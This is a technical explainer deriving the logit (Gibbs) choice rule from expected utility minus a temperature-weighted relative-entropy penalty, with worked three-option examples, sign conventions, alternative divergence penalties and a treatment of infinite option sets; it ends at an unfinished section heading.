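# Logit choice from a relative-entropy penalty: deriving the Gibbs formula and how temperature and reference distribution shape it

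## The choice problem and the quantities in it

A logit choice rule gives each option a probability that rises with the exponential of its utility, so better options are more likely but worse ones keep some chance. Economists call the rule the multinomial logit, and computer scientists and neuroscientists usually call it softmax. Physicists have used the same formula for more than a century and call it the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution.

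One of several ways to derive the logit choice rule starts with a decision maker who chooses a probability distribution over the options instead of a single option. The decision maker trades off expected utility against a penalty for moving away from a reference distribution. When relative entropy measures that move, the best probability for each option is its reference probability multiplied by an exponential of its utility, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

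### Why expected utility needs a second term

Take a finite set of options. Each option x has a utility u(x), a number for how good the option is to the decision maker. A distribution p assigns each option a probability p(x), with the probabilities summing to one, and the expected utility of p is the average

E[u] = Σ p(x) u(x).

Suppose options A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0. A decision maker who picks each with probability one third has an expected utility of 1. Each 0.1 of probability moved from C to A adds 0.2, and each 0.1 moved from B to A adds 0.1, so expected utility is highest when A has probability 1. For any finite set of options, expected utility is an average of the utilities, so it cannot exceed the largest one, and it equals the largest only when all the probability is on options with that utility. If two options tie for best, every split of probability between them is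 optimal, but none is better than choosing one of them with certainty.

Real decision makers are less exact. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope choosing which way to flee. The predator would catch it before it had compared every path. If precision takes time or effort, some imprecision is worth tolerating, and a model of such choices needs a term that penalizes concentrated distributions.

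### Relative entropy

The reference distribution q gives the probabilities the decision maker would use if the penalty for departing from them were prohibitively large. In the example, let q be 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.5 for C, so that habit favours C, the worst option. Expected utility under q is 0.7.

Many authors call q the prior or the default. "Prior" is easily confused with a prior belief, which is a distribution over unknown states of the world, such as whether it will rain, while q is a distribution over the decision maker's own options. The two play different roles once the problem includes information, so it is best not to call q simply "the prior".

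Relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p has moved from q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ).

All logarithms are natural. TU Berlin's *Relative Entropy (Kullback-Leibler Divergence)* gives the usual conventions for zeros, which count a term as zero when p(x) = 0 and as infinite when p(x) > 0 but q(x) = 0.

A case with two options is easy to do by hand. Suppose the reference gives each option a half, and the decision maker picks the first with probability 0.8. Then

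KL(p‖q) = 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193.

The second term is negative because the second option is less likely under p than under q, but the total is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Relative entropy also depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Swapping them here gives 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2) = 0.223.

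The asymmetry is greatest when one distribution gives an option zero probability. Relative entropy stays finite when the chooser drops an option that the reference includes. For example, going from a half-and-half reference to certainty on the first option gives log 2, or about 0.693. But giving any positive probability to an option that the reference excludes makes relative entropy infinite. An option with q(x) = 0 therefore gets zero probability, whatever its utility.

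### The objective and its solution

The decision maker chooses p to maximise

E[u] − τ KL(p‖q), with τ > 0.

The temperature τ is the amount of utility subtracted for each unit of relative entropy. Its reciprocal, β = 1/τ, is the inverse temperature. The larger β is, the more strongly utility affects the choice.

In *Logit price dynamics*, Costain and Nakov (2018) model shops that reset their prices. They assume that a firm spends κ hours of staff time per unit of relative entropy between its chosen distribution over prices and a default one, so τ is a monetary cost equal to κ times the wage. Using the default distribution costs nothing. In their benchmark calibration, firms spend roughly 0.9% of revenue on making decisions and lose about another 0.5% by setting prices that are not the best available. These figures come from a fitted model rather than direct measurement, but they suggest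 that the penalty need not be large to matter.

The distribution that solves the problem is

p(x) = q(x) exp(βu(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ q(x) exp(βu(x)).

This is the Gibbs distribution. The normalising sum Z, which physicists call the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula follows from the first-order condition that no small shift of probability between options improves the objective. When q is uniform, its weights cancel and p(x) is proportional to exp(βu(x)), which is the logit rule.

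In the example at β = 1, the products are 0.2e² = 1.478 for A, 0.3e = 0.815 for B and 0.5 for C. They sum to Z = 2.793. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of about 0.529, 0.292 and 0.179. A has gone from the least likely option to the most likely, B has barely moved, and C has lost almost two thirds of its probability. It helps to put this answer next to the two extremes:

| Distribution over A, B, C | Expected utility | Relative entropy | Utility minus penalty (τ = 1) |
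|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the reference: 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 |
| Always A: 1, 0, 0 | 2.000 | 1.609 | 0.391 |
| Gibbs distribution: 0.529, 0.292, 0.179 | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 |

At this temperature, always choosing A is worse than not deliberating at all. The Gibbs distribution achieves about half of the available gain in expected utility with a fifth of the relative entropy that always choosing A requires. Its last column gives the penalised value, 1.027, which is the maximum of expected utility minus the penalty and always equals τ log Z. Ortega and Braun interpret this value as a certainty equivalent, the sure payoff worth as much to the decision maker as the choice with its penalty included.

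### Three sign conventions

Much of the confusion in this literature is about signs. Authors write the trade-off in three ways that look equivalent, but one of them has a different solution.

Convention (a), used above, maximises E[u] − τKL. Convention (b) comes from physics, where low-energy states are favoured, and replaces utility with a cost c(x). *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) uses this form, minimising expected cost plus τKL to get a solution proportional to q(x) exp(−βc(x)). Setting c = −u makes this objective the negative of the one in (a), so the two conventions are equivalent. Convention (c) keeps utility but minimises E[u] + τKL. Its solution is proportional to q(x) exp(−βu(x)), which tilts the distribution towards low-utility outcomes.

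| Convention | Problem | Solution proportional to | A, B, C at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | maximise E[u] − τKL | q exp(βu) | 0.529, 0.292, 0.179 |
| (b), with c = −u | minimise E[c] + τKL | q exp(−βc) | 0.529, 0.292, 0.179 |
| (c) | minimise E[u] + τKL | q exp(−βu) | 0.042, 0.173, 0.784 |

Convention (c) makes little sense as a model of what someone would choose. It is useful when A, B and C are outcomes that the decision maker does not control and p is a deliberately pessimistic belief about them. From here on, we use (a), except when discussing worst-case beliefs, where we use (c). Convention (b) needs no separate treatment because substituting c = −u turns it into (a).

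Ortega and Braun cover (a) and (c) with a single formula by letting β go negative, but the formula is easy to misread. Their display has "max" in front of the objective for every β, although the Gibbs distribution minimizes the objective when β is negative. Their wording, that p "extremizes" the objective, is right in both cases. An earlier corollary in the same paper also omits the reference weights from Z, which would make the three probabilities in the example add up to about 0.25. This report keeps τ and β positive and distinguishes (a) from (c) by the sign in front of u.

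The letters also vary. Costain and Nakov write the temperature as κ. Ortega and Braun write it as α in their earlier paper, *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010), where β is an unrelated additive constant. Logarithms in that paper are to base 2, so relative entropy is in bits. A bit is 0.693 natural units, so a temperature per bit is 0.693 times the corresponding temperature per natural unit.

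### Where the formula came from

The exponential form was used in physics well before anyone applied it to choice. In the statistical mechanics that J. Willard Gibbs set out in 1902, the probability that a system at a given temperature is in a particular state falls exponentially with that state's energy. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, treated this as a problem of inference. When we know only part of the truth about a system, such as its average energy, Jaynes recommended using the distribution with the greatest entropy, −Σ p(x) log p(x), among those consistent with what we know, and showed that the usual rules of statistical mechanics follow. With n states and a uniform q, KL(p‖q) equals log n minus the entropy of p, so maximising entropy means staying as close as possible to uniform. Gottwald and Braun point out that with a non-uniform starting point,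 the same principle becomes one of minimum relative entropy. Jaynes's distribution, though, describes what an observer should believe rather than how anyone chooses.

The formula arose separately in the study of choice. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed an axiom about choice probabilities in the 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. It implies what Decision Science News describes as the ratio rule, in which an option's probability is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. The Gibbs distribution has this form, with q(x) exp(βu(x)) as the strength of option x.

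The idea that accuracy carries a disutility came from game theory. Van Damme (1987), in *Control Costs*, studied games in which players incur more disutility the better they control their own actions, and Stahl (1990), in *Entropy control costs and entropic equilibria*, made the disutility of influencing one's errors proportional to the reduction in entropy. Mattsson and Weibull (2000; journal version 2002), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, applied the idea to individual decisions. Their decision maker knows which outcome is desirable but has to make an effort to avoid mistakes in bringing it about, and the disutility of that effort is subtracted from the utility of the result. They characterise one disutility function by axioms, and the multinomial logit follows as a special case. On this reading, q describes choice with no effort, KL(p‖q) is the amount of effort, and τ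 is the disutility per unit of effort, so choice remains random because some mistakes are not worth the effort of preventing.

The effort account differs from the more common explanation of the logit, the random-utility model, in which each option's utility gets a random shock and the decision maker chooses the option with the highest total. The two accounts can give the same choice probabilities but different measures of welfare. For example, when two options both have utility 1, τ = 1 and the reference distribution is uniform, having the second option raises the expected highest total under random utility by log 2, or 0.693, because it adds a second draw of the shock. Under the effort account, the penalised value is 1 with either one option or two. Mattsson and Weibull describe this as a normalisation of achieved utility for the number of alternatives. This seems more sensible than the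 random-utility result if the second option merely copies the first, but less so if variety itself has value.

Ortega and Braun arrive at the same objective from limits on information processing. They compare narrowing down a decision to compressing a gas molecule's box to a fraction r of its volume, which takes work proportional to −log r. They postulate that the cost of a narrowing depends only on its probability, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that less probable results cost more. Only a multiple of −log r, where r is now the probability, meets all of these conditions. In the running example, going straight to A costs −log 0.2 = 1.609 at τ = 1. Ruling out C first costs −log 0.5 = 0.693, and then settling on A costs −log 0.4 = 0.916, for the same total. The postulate that less probable results cost more is probably the most contestable. It fits a search through many candidates,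 where a rare target takes longer to find. It fits less well when an option is rare only because the decision maker seldom wants it. Someone who almost never orders fish can order it as easily as anything else.

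## Deriving the choice rule from the first-order conditions

The probabilities must sum to one, so the decision maker cannot raise one without lowering another. A Lagrange multiplier, η, handles this constraint by subtracting η from the objective for each unit of probability. With the right η, the decision maker can choose each p(x) separately and the total still comes to one. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) works through this method in full for a model of how people accept or reject an AI assistant's suggestions.

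The Lagrangian is the objective minus the price of any probability beyond one:

L = Σ p(x) u(x) − τ Σ p(x) log( p(x)/q(x) ) − η( Σ p(x) − 1 ).

Suppose for now that every option has q(x) > 0. Setting the derivative with respect to p(x) to zero gives one first-order condition per option:

u(x) − τ( log( p(x)/q(x) ) + 1 ) − η = 0.

The first term is the utility gained per unit of extra probability on x, and the second is the resulting increase in the penalty. The "+1" comes from the product rule. Differentiating the first factor of p log(p/q) gives log(p/q), and differentiating the second gives p · (1/p) = 1.

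The marginal value of an option is u − τ(log(p/q) + 1). The condition requires all options to have the same marginal value, η. If A's were higher than C's, moving a little probability from C to A would improve the objective. At the reference distribution with τ = 1, the marginal values of A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1. Moving 0.01 of probability from C to A raises expected utility by 0.02 and the penalty by only about 0.0003. As A becomes more likely, its log(p/q) rises and its marginal value falls, until all three marginal values are equal at the optimum.

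### Solving for the probabilities

Dividing the condition by τ and rearranging gives

log( p(x)/q(x) ) = βu(x) − βη − 1.

Exponentiating both sides removes the logarithm, and multiplying by q(x) leaves p(x) alone on the left:

p(x) = q(x) exp(βu(x)) · exp(−βη − 1).

The last factor is the same for every option, so it only rescales the weights q(x) exp(βu(x)). Since the probabilities sum to one, the factor must be 1/Z, where Z is the sum of the weights. Therefore

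p(x) = q(x) exp(βu(x)) / Z, with η = τ log Z − τ.

The "+1" cancels out of p because it multiplies every weight by 1/e, and dividing by the total removes any common factor. It remains only in η, as the −τ. Belousov and Peters (2018), in *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement*, avoid the "+1" by adding −(p − q) to each option's term in the penalty. These additions sum to zero when p and q are both distributions, so the penalty is unchanged, but its slope becomes log(p/q) and the multiplier becomes τ log Z, the penalised value.

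The multiplier's sign is a convention too. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds the constraint term to the Lagrangian instead of subtracting it, which reverses the sign of η but does not change p.

For A, B and C at β = 1, the steps give:

| Option | Utility | Weight q·exp(u) | Probability | log(p/q) | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
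| A | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 | 0.027 |
| B | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 | 0.027 |
| C | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 | 0.027 |

With Z = 2.793 as before, η = log Z − 1 = 0.027, which matches the last column. Rewriting the solution as p/q = exp(β(u − τ log Z)) shows that an option gains probability only if its utility exceeds the penalised value τ log Z, which is 1.027 here. B's probability barely changes because its utility of 1 is just below that value.

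### Why no option drops out, and why there is only one optimum

The derivation ignored the requirement that probabilities cannot be negative. A full treatment, such as the one in *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), gives each option a second multiplier, which can be positive only if that option's probability is zero. With relative entropy, these multipliers are all zero because the optimum gives every option some probability. As p(x) approaches zero, log(p/q) falls without limit, so the marginal value of adding probability to x rises without limit.

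For example, suppose the decision maker always picks A and considers giving C a probability of 0.001. Expected utility would fall by 0.002, but at τ = 1 the penalty would fall by 0.0088, from 1.6094 to 1.6006, so the change is an improvement. A lower temperature or a larger utility gap reduces the probability worth giving C, but never to zero.

Options with q(x) = 0 need separate handling because log(p/q) is undefined for them. Giving any of them positive probability would make the penalty infinite, so we can drop them before differentiating. The formula also gives them zero probability, since zero times any finite exponential is zero. Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry of the Relative Entropy in the Regularization of Empirical Risk Minimization*, study the same problem with statistical models as the options and their errors on data as the costs. They point out that a model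 the reference excludes keeps zero probability however much data is observed.

A first-order condition can hold at a maximum, a minimum or neither. Here it gives a maximum because relative entropy is strictly convex in p, while expected utility is linear in p. The second derivative of p log(p/q) is 1/p, which is positive, so averaging two different distributions always gives a smaller penalty than the average of their penalties. The expected utility of the averaged distribution equals the average of the two expected utilities.

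The midpoint between the reference distribution and always choosing A is 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25. At τ = 1, it scores 0.968 after the penalty, while the two endpoints score 0.700 and 0.391, an average of 0.545. If two different distributions were both optimal, their midpoint would likewise score higher than either, which is impossible. So the distribution that satisfies the first-order conditions is the only optimum. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) also gives a proof without calculus, based on one equation about relative entropy.

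### Where the sign flips in the other conventions

Convention (b) minimises expected cost plus τKL. Its first-order condition is

c(x) + τ( log( p(x)/q(x) ) + 1 ) − η = 0, so log( p(x)/q(x) ) = −βc(x) + βη − 1.

Convention (c) minimises expected utility plus τKL, and its condition is

u(x) + τ( log( p(x)/q(x) ) + 1 ) − η = 0, so log( p(x)/q(x) ) = −βu(x) + βη − 1.

In (b) and (c), the payoff and the logarithm have the same sign on the left, so one of them changes sign when moved to the right. In (a) they have opposite signs, so the exponent has no minus sign. Exponentiating and normalising gives q exp(−βc)/Z for (b) and q exp(−βu)/Z for (c), each with its own Z. Substituting c = −u cancels the minus sign in (b), but the one in (c) remains.

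Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, state that their single formula for (a) and (c) gives the maximiser when the inverse temperature is positive and the minimiser when it is negative. The distinction matters because someone who mistakenly writes "maximise E[u] + τKL" gets the same first-order condition as (c). At τ = 1, the solution is (0.042, 0.173, 0.784), where the objective takes its lowest value, 0.450. Always choosing A would give 3.609.

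### Computing the weights without overflow

A computer can't evaluate the formula directly at low temperatures because the exponentials become too large. Standard double-precision arithmetic overflows once the exponent passes about 709, which happens for a utility of 2 when τ is below about 0.0028.

The remedy is to subtract the largest utility, M, from every utility before exponentiating. This multiplies every weight by exp(−βM), which cancels when the weights are normalised. In the example M = 2, and the weights at β = 1 become 0.2, 0.110 and 0.068. Dividing them by their sum, 0.378, gives 0.529, 0.292 and 0.179 again. Adding βM to the logarithm of the new sum recovers the original log Z: 2 + log 0.378 = 1.027. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) uses the same technique to turn a language model's log-likelihoods for two responses into a reference distribution.

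After the subtraction, very small weights may round to zero, which usually does no harm. But if M comes from an option that the reference excludes, and that option has a utility of, say, 1,000, the weights of A, B and C will all round to zero and the program will divide zero by zero. It is safer to subtract the largest value of log q(x) + βu(x) among the options with positive q.

### What other penalties would give

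The exponential comes from the choice of relative entropy as the penalty. To see this, replace relative entropy with Σ q(x) f( p(x)/q(x) ), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Relative entropy is the case f(x) = x log x. The first-order condition becomes

u(x) − τf′( p(x)/q(x) ) = η,

which appears in this general form in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020). To solve it, apply the inverse of f′ to (u − η)/τ and multiply by q. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) gives this solution and lists the slopes for several common penalties.

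Normalisation was easy with relative entropy because η factored out. For η to factor out in general, the inverse of f′ must turn u − η into a product of one term in u and one in η. Among continuous functions, only exponentials do this, so f′(x) must have the form a log x + b. Integrating gives f(x) = a x log x + (b − a)(x − 1), and the second part sums to zero over the options, so the penalty is relative entropy times a constant. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* states that the sum constraint cannot determine η for any other slope. That claim is too strong, since η can still be computed for the two penalties below, one of them by a simple formula.

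#### Relative entropy with its arguments reversed

Reversing the arguments gives the penalty KL(q‖p), for which f(x) = −log x. The first-order condition becomes u + τq/p = η. The solution is

p(x) = τq(x) / (η − u(x)).

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives this rule and notes that η must exceed the largest utility, or some probabilities would be negative. In the example at τ = 1, the sum constraint is a cubic equation in η with roots of 0.320, 1.326 and 2.353. Only 2.353 exceeds the largest utility, which is 2, and it gives probabilities of 0.566, 0.222 and 0.212.

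Compared with the Gibbs distribution, A and C have both gained at B's expense. *EMA Policy Gradient* explains this by finding the utilities that would produce the same choice probabilities under the ordinary penalty. These utilities are −τ log(η − u) plus a constant. This transformation stretches differences near the top and compresses them near the bottom. In the example, the gap of 1 between A and B becomes 1.34, and the gap of 1 between B and C becomes 0.55.

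The difference is much larger at low temperatures. At τ = 0.1, the reversed penalty gives C a probability of about 0.025, while the Gibbs distribution gives it about 5 in a billion. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that under the reversed penalty the total probability of all options but the best is at most τ(1 − q)/Δ, where q is the best option's reference probability and Δ is its lead over the second best. This bound, which is proportional to τ, is 0.08 here, and the actual total is 0.054.

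Under the reversed penalty, an option with zero reference probability gets positive probability if its utility is above η. Daunas and colleagues conclude that such options stay at zero under either penalty, but this is true only of the original one. For example, suppose we add an option D with utility 3 and q = 0. KL(q‖p) has no term for D, so putting probability on D raises the penalty only by reducing the probabilities of the other options. At τ = 1 the optimum has η = 3 and gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.200, 0.150, 0.167 and 0.483. Adding D raises expected utility minus penalty from 1.043 to 1.243.

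The names of the two penalties vary between papers, so it is best to check the formula. *EMA Policy Gradient* and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* call KL(p‖q) the "reverse" divergence, while Belousov and Peters use that word for KL(q‖p).

#### A quadratic penalty

With f(x) = (x − 1)²/2, the slope is x − 1 and the condition gives

p(x) = q(x)( 1 + (u(x) − η)/τ ),

as long as none of these is negative. Summing over the options shows that η is the expected utility under the reference, 0.7 in the example. At τ = 1 the probabilities are 0.46, 0.39 and 0.15. At τ = 0.5 the same formula gives 0.72, 0.48 and −0.20, which sum to one but are not a distribution. Now the non-negativity constraint binds. C drops out, and solving again for A and B alone gives η = 0.9 and probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36.

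Belousov and Peters show that this begins when the temperature equals the amount by which the worst option's utility falls below the reference average, so C's probability reaches zero once τ falls to 0.7. B's probability reaches zero at τ = 0.2. Below that, the decision maker picks A with certainty even though the penalty is still positive. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* proves that the optimum is unique for any strictly convex f, including truncated cases like this one. The paper defines the quadratic penalty without the factor of one half, so its temperatures must be half as large to give the same choices.

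Whether an option can drop out depends on the penalty's slope at zero probability, not its size there. Friedrich (2025) notes in *The geometry of moral decision making* that choosing one option with certainty gives a finite KL(p‖q) but an infinite KL(q‖p). The quadratic penalty is also finite under certainty. But certainty is never optimal under ordinary relative entropy, KL(p‖q), because its slope at zero is infinite. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that, for smooth f whose slope has a limit at zero, every optimal solution gives every option in the reference positive probability exactly when that limit is minus infinity. Their result does not require f to be convex, although without convexity there may be several optima.

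| Penalty | f(x) | A, B, C at τ = 1 | A, B, C at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖q) | x log x | 0.529, 0.292, 0.179 | 0.801, 0.163, 0.037 |
| KL(q‖p) | −log x | 0.566, 0.222, 0.212 | 0.750, 0.132, 0.117 |
| Quadratic | (x − 1)²/2 | 0.46, 0.39, 0.15 | 0.64, 0.36, 0 |

All three penalties have the same curvature at p = q, so they give nearly the same probabilities when choices stay close to the reference. At τ = 10, the probability of A is 0.227, 0.228 and 0.226 under the three penalties. Finding out which penalty is right therefore requires data on choices far from the reference, especially on how often people pick bad options when the stakes are high.

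### Common algebra errors

Many mistakes in the derivation don't show up at τ = 1, where τ and β are equal, so it is better to test a formula at another temperature. At τ = 0.5, the correct probabilities in the example are 0.801, 0.163 and 0.037.

| Error | Result at τ = 0.5 | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−βu) in place of exp(βu) | 0.007, 0.075, 0.919 | The worst option gains probability |
| exp(τu) in place of exp(βu) | 0.353, 0.322, 0.325 | Lowering τ moves choices towards the reference |
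| Leaving out q everywhere | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | Equal utilities give a uniform distribution instead of q |
| Raising q to the power β | 0.705, 0.215, 0.081 | Equal utilities do not give back q |
| Keeping the "+1" after dividing by Z | 0.295, 0.060, 0.013 | The probabilities sum to 1/e, or 0.368 |

An easy mistake in code is to add log q to the utilities and then divide the sum by the temperature, which raises q to the power β. Only the utilities should be divided by the temperature.

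Checking that the probabilities sum to one catches only the last error in the table. It would also catch a misprint in Belousov and Peters, whose final version of the quadratic rule divides the whole bracket by the temperature instead of just the utility term. The printed probabilities sum to 1/τ, so they are right only at τ = 1. A stronger test is to compute u − τ log(p/q) for each option, because the correct solution gives the same value, τ log Z, for all of them. Leaving out q at τ = 0.5 gives three different values, about 1.27, 1.47 and 1.72.

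## Checking the solution and finding when none exists

We derived the Gibbs distribution using a Lagrangian and calculus, but we can confirm the formula with a few lines of algebra. These also give the exact loss from choosing any other distribution. The same algebra also works for infinite sets of options, where an optimum may not exist.

### The identity

Write p* for the Gibbs distribution, so that p*(x) = q(x) exp(βu(x)) / Z, and E_p[u] for expected utility under p. Then every distribution p satisfies

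E_p[u] − τKL(p‖q) = τ log Z − τKL(p‖p*).

To prove this, take the logarithm of the formula for p* and solve for utility:

u(x) = τ log Z + τ log( p*(x)/q(x) ).

Averaging both sides over p gives

E_p[u] = τ log Z + τ Σ p(x) log( p*(x)/q(x) ).

Subtracting τKL(p‖q), which is τ Σ p(x) log( p(x)/q(x) ), cancels the q terms and leaves τ log Z + τ Σ p(x) log( p*(x)/p(x) ). The sum over x is −KL(p‖p*), so the result is τ log Z − τKL(p‖p*). If p puts positive probability on an option that has zero probability under q, both sides are minus infinity.

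On the right-hand side, p appears only in KL(p‖p*), which is zero when p = p* and positive otherwise. So p* is the only maximizer, the maximum value is τ log Z, and any other distribution p gives a value that is lower by τ KL(p‖p*).

The proof uses the fact that relative entropy is never negative, which follows from the inequality log t ≤ t − 1 for t > 0, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = p*(x)/p(x) and averaging over p gives −KL(p‖p*) ≤ Σ p*(x) − Σ p(x), where both sums run over the options with p(x) > 0. The second sum is 1 and the first is at most 1, so KL(p‖p*) ≥ 0.

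In the running example at τ = 1, the two parts add up to 1.027 in every row, apart from rounding:

| Distribution over A, B, C | Utility minus penalty | KL(p‖p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs: 0.529, 0.292, 0.179 | 1.027 | 0 |
| Uniform: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.930 | 0.097 |
| Reference: 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.327 |
| Always A | 0.391 | 0.637 |
| Always C | −0.693 | 1.720 |

The loss from always choosing A is −log 0.529 = 0.637. In general, always choosing option x loses −τ log p*(x), so the loss is larger for options with lower Gibbs probability.

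The same reasoning works for groups of options. A decision maker who must choose from a set S does best by restricting p* to S and rescaling it to sum to one, which lowers the objective by −τ log p*(S). For example, ruling out C lowers it by −log 0.821 = 0.197. Under any other restriction on p, the best permitted distribution is the one with the smallest KL(p‖p*).

Small errors reduce the objective very little, because KL(p‖p*) grows with the square of the error when p is close to p*. Rounding the probabilities to 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18 lowers it by only about 0.00001. A decision maker therefore has almost no incentive to choose the exact probabilities, and we should not expect real choices to match the formula exactly even if the model is correct.

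### A route without calculus, and the names for the result

Marc Dymetman's *Exponential families from a single KL identity* reaches the same result from a more general starting point. Take two inverse temperatures, β₁ and β₂, with Gibbs distributions p₁ and p₂ and normalising sums Z₁ and Z₂. Since log(p₁/p₂) is a constant plus (β₁ − β₂)u, averaging it over any p gives

KL(p‖p₂) − KL(p‖p₁) = log Z₂ − log Z₁ + (β₁ − β₂) E_p[u].

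Setting β₁ = 0 makes p₁ the reference distribution and Z₁ equal to 1. Multiplying by τ and rearranging then gives the identity above. The rest of the proof uses only the fact that relative entropy is never negative, so it doesn't require differentiating, checking for a maximum or treating zero probabilities separately. The Lagrangian is still useful for finding the formula, which the algebraic proof needs as its starting point.

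Dymetman also uses the identity to show that p* has the lowest relative entropy of all distributions with the same expected utility. If E_p[u] equals expected utility under p*, the utility terms cancel and

KL(p‖q) = KL(p*‖q) + KL(p‖p*).

For instance, the distribution that puts probability 0.675 on A and 0.325 on C has the same expected utility as the Gibbs distribution, 1.350. But its relative entropy is 0.681, more than twice the Gibbs distribution's 0.323.

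Rodríguez Gálvez's *The Gibbs variational principle and the Donsker-Varadhan lemma* takes its title from the result's two common names. It traces the first to Theorem III in Chapter XI of Gibbs's 1902 book and the second to a 1975 paper by Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan. Gibbs's theorem states that the Gibbs distribution, which Gibbs called canonical, minimizes the average log-probability of a system's states plus their average energy divided by temperature. This is convention (b) with a uniform reference. Rodríguez Gálvez admits being unable to follow Gibbs's own argument and proves the modern version by substitution instead.

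Strictly, the two names refer to different halves of the result. The Gibbs variational principle fixes the utilities and searches over distributions:

log Z = the largest value of βE_p[u] − KL(p‖q) over all p.

The Donsker–Varadhan formula fixes the distributions and searches over functions g:

KL(p‖q) = the largest value of E_p[g] − log E_q[exp(g)] over all g.

Both follow from the identity with g = βu. The expression in the second is less than KL(p‖q) by KL(p‖p*), so it equals KL(p‖q) when g = log(p/q), which makes the Gibbs distribution p* equal to p. Any other g gives a lower bound. For example, if p always chooses A, using the utilities 2, 1 and 0 as g gives 2 − 1.027 = 0.973, while the relative entropy is 1.609.

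*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) keeps the same distinction, but many authors do not. *Information on trajectories* (2026) states the full identity, including the KL(p‖p*) term, and uses both names for it. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) calls the first half "essentially Gibbs' own principle" in modern language. Machine-learning researchers know the identity as the evidence lower bound (ELBO) decomposition. There, the options are hypotheses, q is the prior over them, and u is the log-likelihood of the data. At τ = 1, p* is the Bayesian posterior and log Z is the log-probability of the data.

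### The penalised value as a soft maximum

The value τ log Z always lies between the average utility under the reference q and the highest utility. The decision maker can choose q, where the penalty is zero, so the value is at least the average. Expected utility never exceeds the highest utility, and the penalty only subtracts from it, so the value is at most the highest utility. In the example, 1.027 lies between 0.7 and 2.

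We can get a tighter lower bound on τ log Z by considering the best option alone. If it has utility M and reference probability q(M), then choosing it with certainty is worth M − τ log(1/q(M)), so τ log Z is at least that. At τ = 0.1 the bound is 2 − 0.161 = 1.839, which matches τ log Z to three decimal places. At τ = 10, τ log Z is 0.731, close to the reference average.

For these reasons τ log Z is often called a soft maximum. It depends on the utility of every option the reference includes, unlike an ordinary maximum. Raising the utility of x by a small amount raises τ log Z by about p*(x) times that amount. If A's utility goes from 2 to 2.1, this approximation gives a rise of about 0.053. The actual rise is 0.054, slightly more because A's probability increases with its utility.

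Dymetman applies the name to τ log Σ exp(βu(x)), which leaves out the reference weights. With k options and a uniform reference, this exceeds the penalised value by τ log k and can be larger than every utility. For A, B and C at τ = 1 it is 2.408, while the penalised value under a uniform reference is 1.309. The choice probabilities are the same either way, but only 1.309 is the value of the decision maker's problem.

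### Infinitely many options

The identity also holds for a countable set of options, such as the whole numbers, if the sums converge. For a continuous set, p and q become densities and integrals replace the sums. If q is uniform between 0 and 1 and u(x) = x, then at τ = 1 the Gibbs density is eˣ/(e − 1). Its penalised value is log(e − 1) ≈ 0.541, just above 0.5, the average of u under q.

A continuous reference distribution gives every point probability zero, so putting positive probability on any one point makes relative entropy infinite. The decision maker can therefore concentrate on a narrow range near the best option but cannot choose that option with certainty.

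The other new requirement is that Z be finite. This always holds with finitely many options, but with infinitely many, the weights q(x) exp(βu(x)) may have an infinite total, and then no constant can rescale them into probabilities.

Suppose q is exponential with rate r, so its density is r exp(−rx) for x ≥ 0, and let u(x) = x. The weights are r exp(−(r − β)x). If β < r, they integrate to Z = r/(r − β), and the Gibbs distribution is exponential with the lower rate r − β. With r = 1 and τ = 2, so that β = 0.5, average utility rises from 1 under the reference to 2. Relative entropy is 0.307, so the penalty is 0.614 and the penalised value is 1.386, which equals 2 log 2.

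If β ≥ r, the weights do not decay to zero as x grows, and Z is infinite. The threshold is r because of the tradeoff facing a decision maker who draws only from options above some level x. The reference gives those options a total probability of exp(−rx), so restricting choice to them adds rx units of relative entropy, a penalty of τrx in utility. The gain is about x. The penalty outweighs the gain at high levels when τr > 1, which is the same as β < r, but when τr < 1, raising x always increases utility net of the penalty.

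The two effects roughly cancel when β = r, but there is still no optimum. With r = 1 and τ = 1, an exponential distribution with mean m has a value of 1 + log m after the penalty, which grows without bound as m increases. The value is 3.3 for a mean of 10, 7.9 for a mean of 1,000 and 14.8 for a mean of 1,000,000.

#### What an infinite Z means

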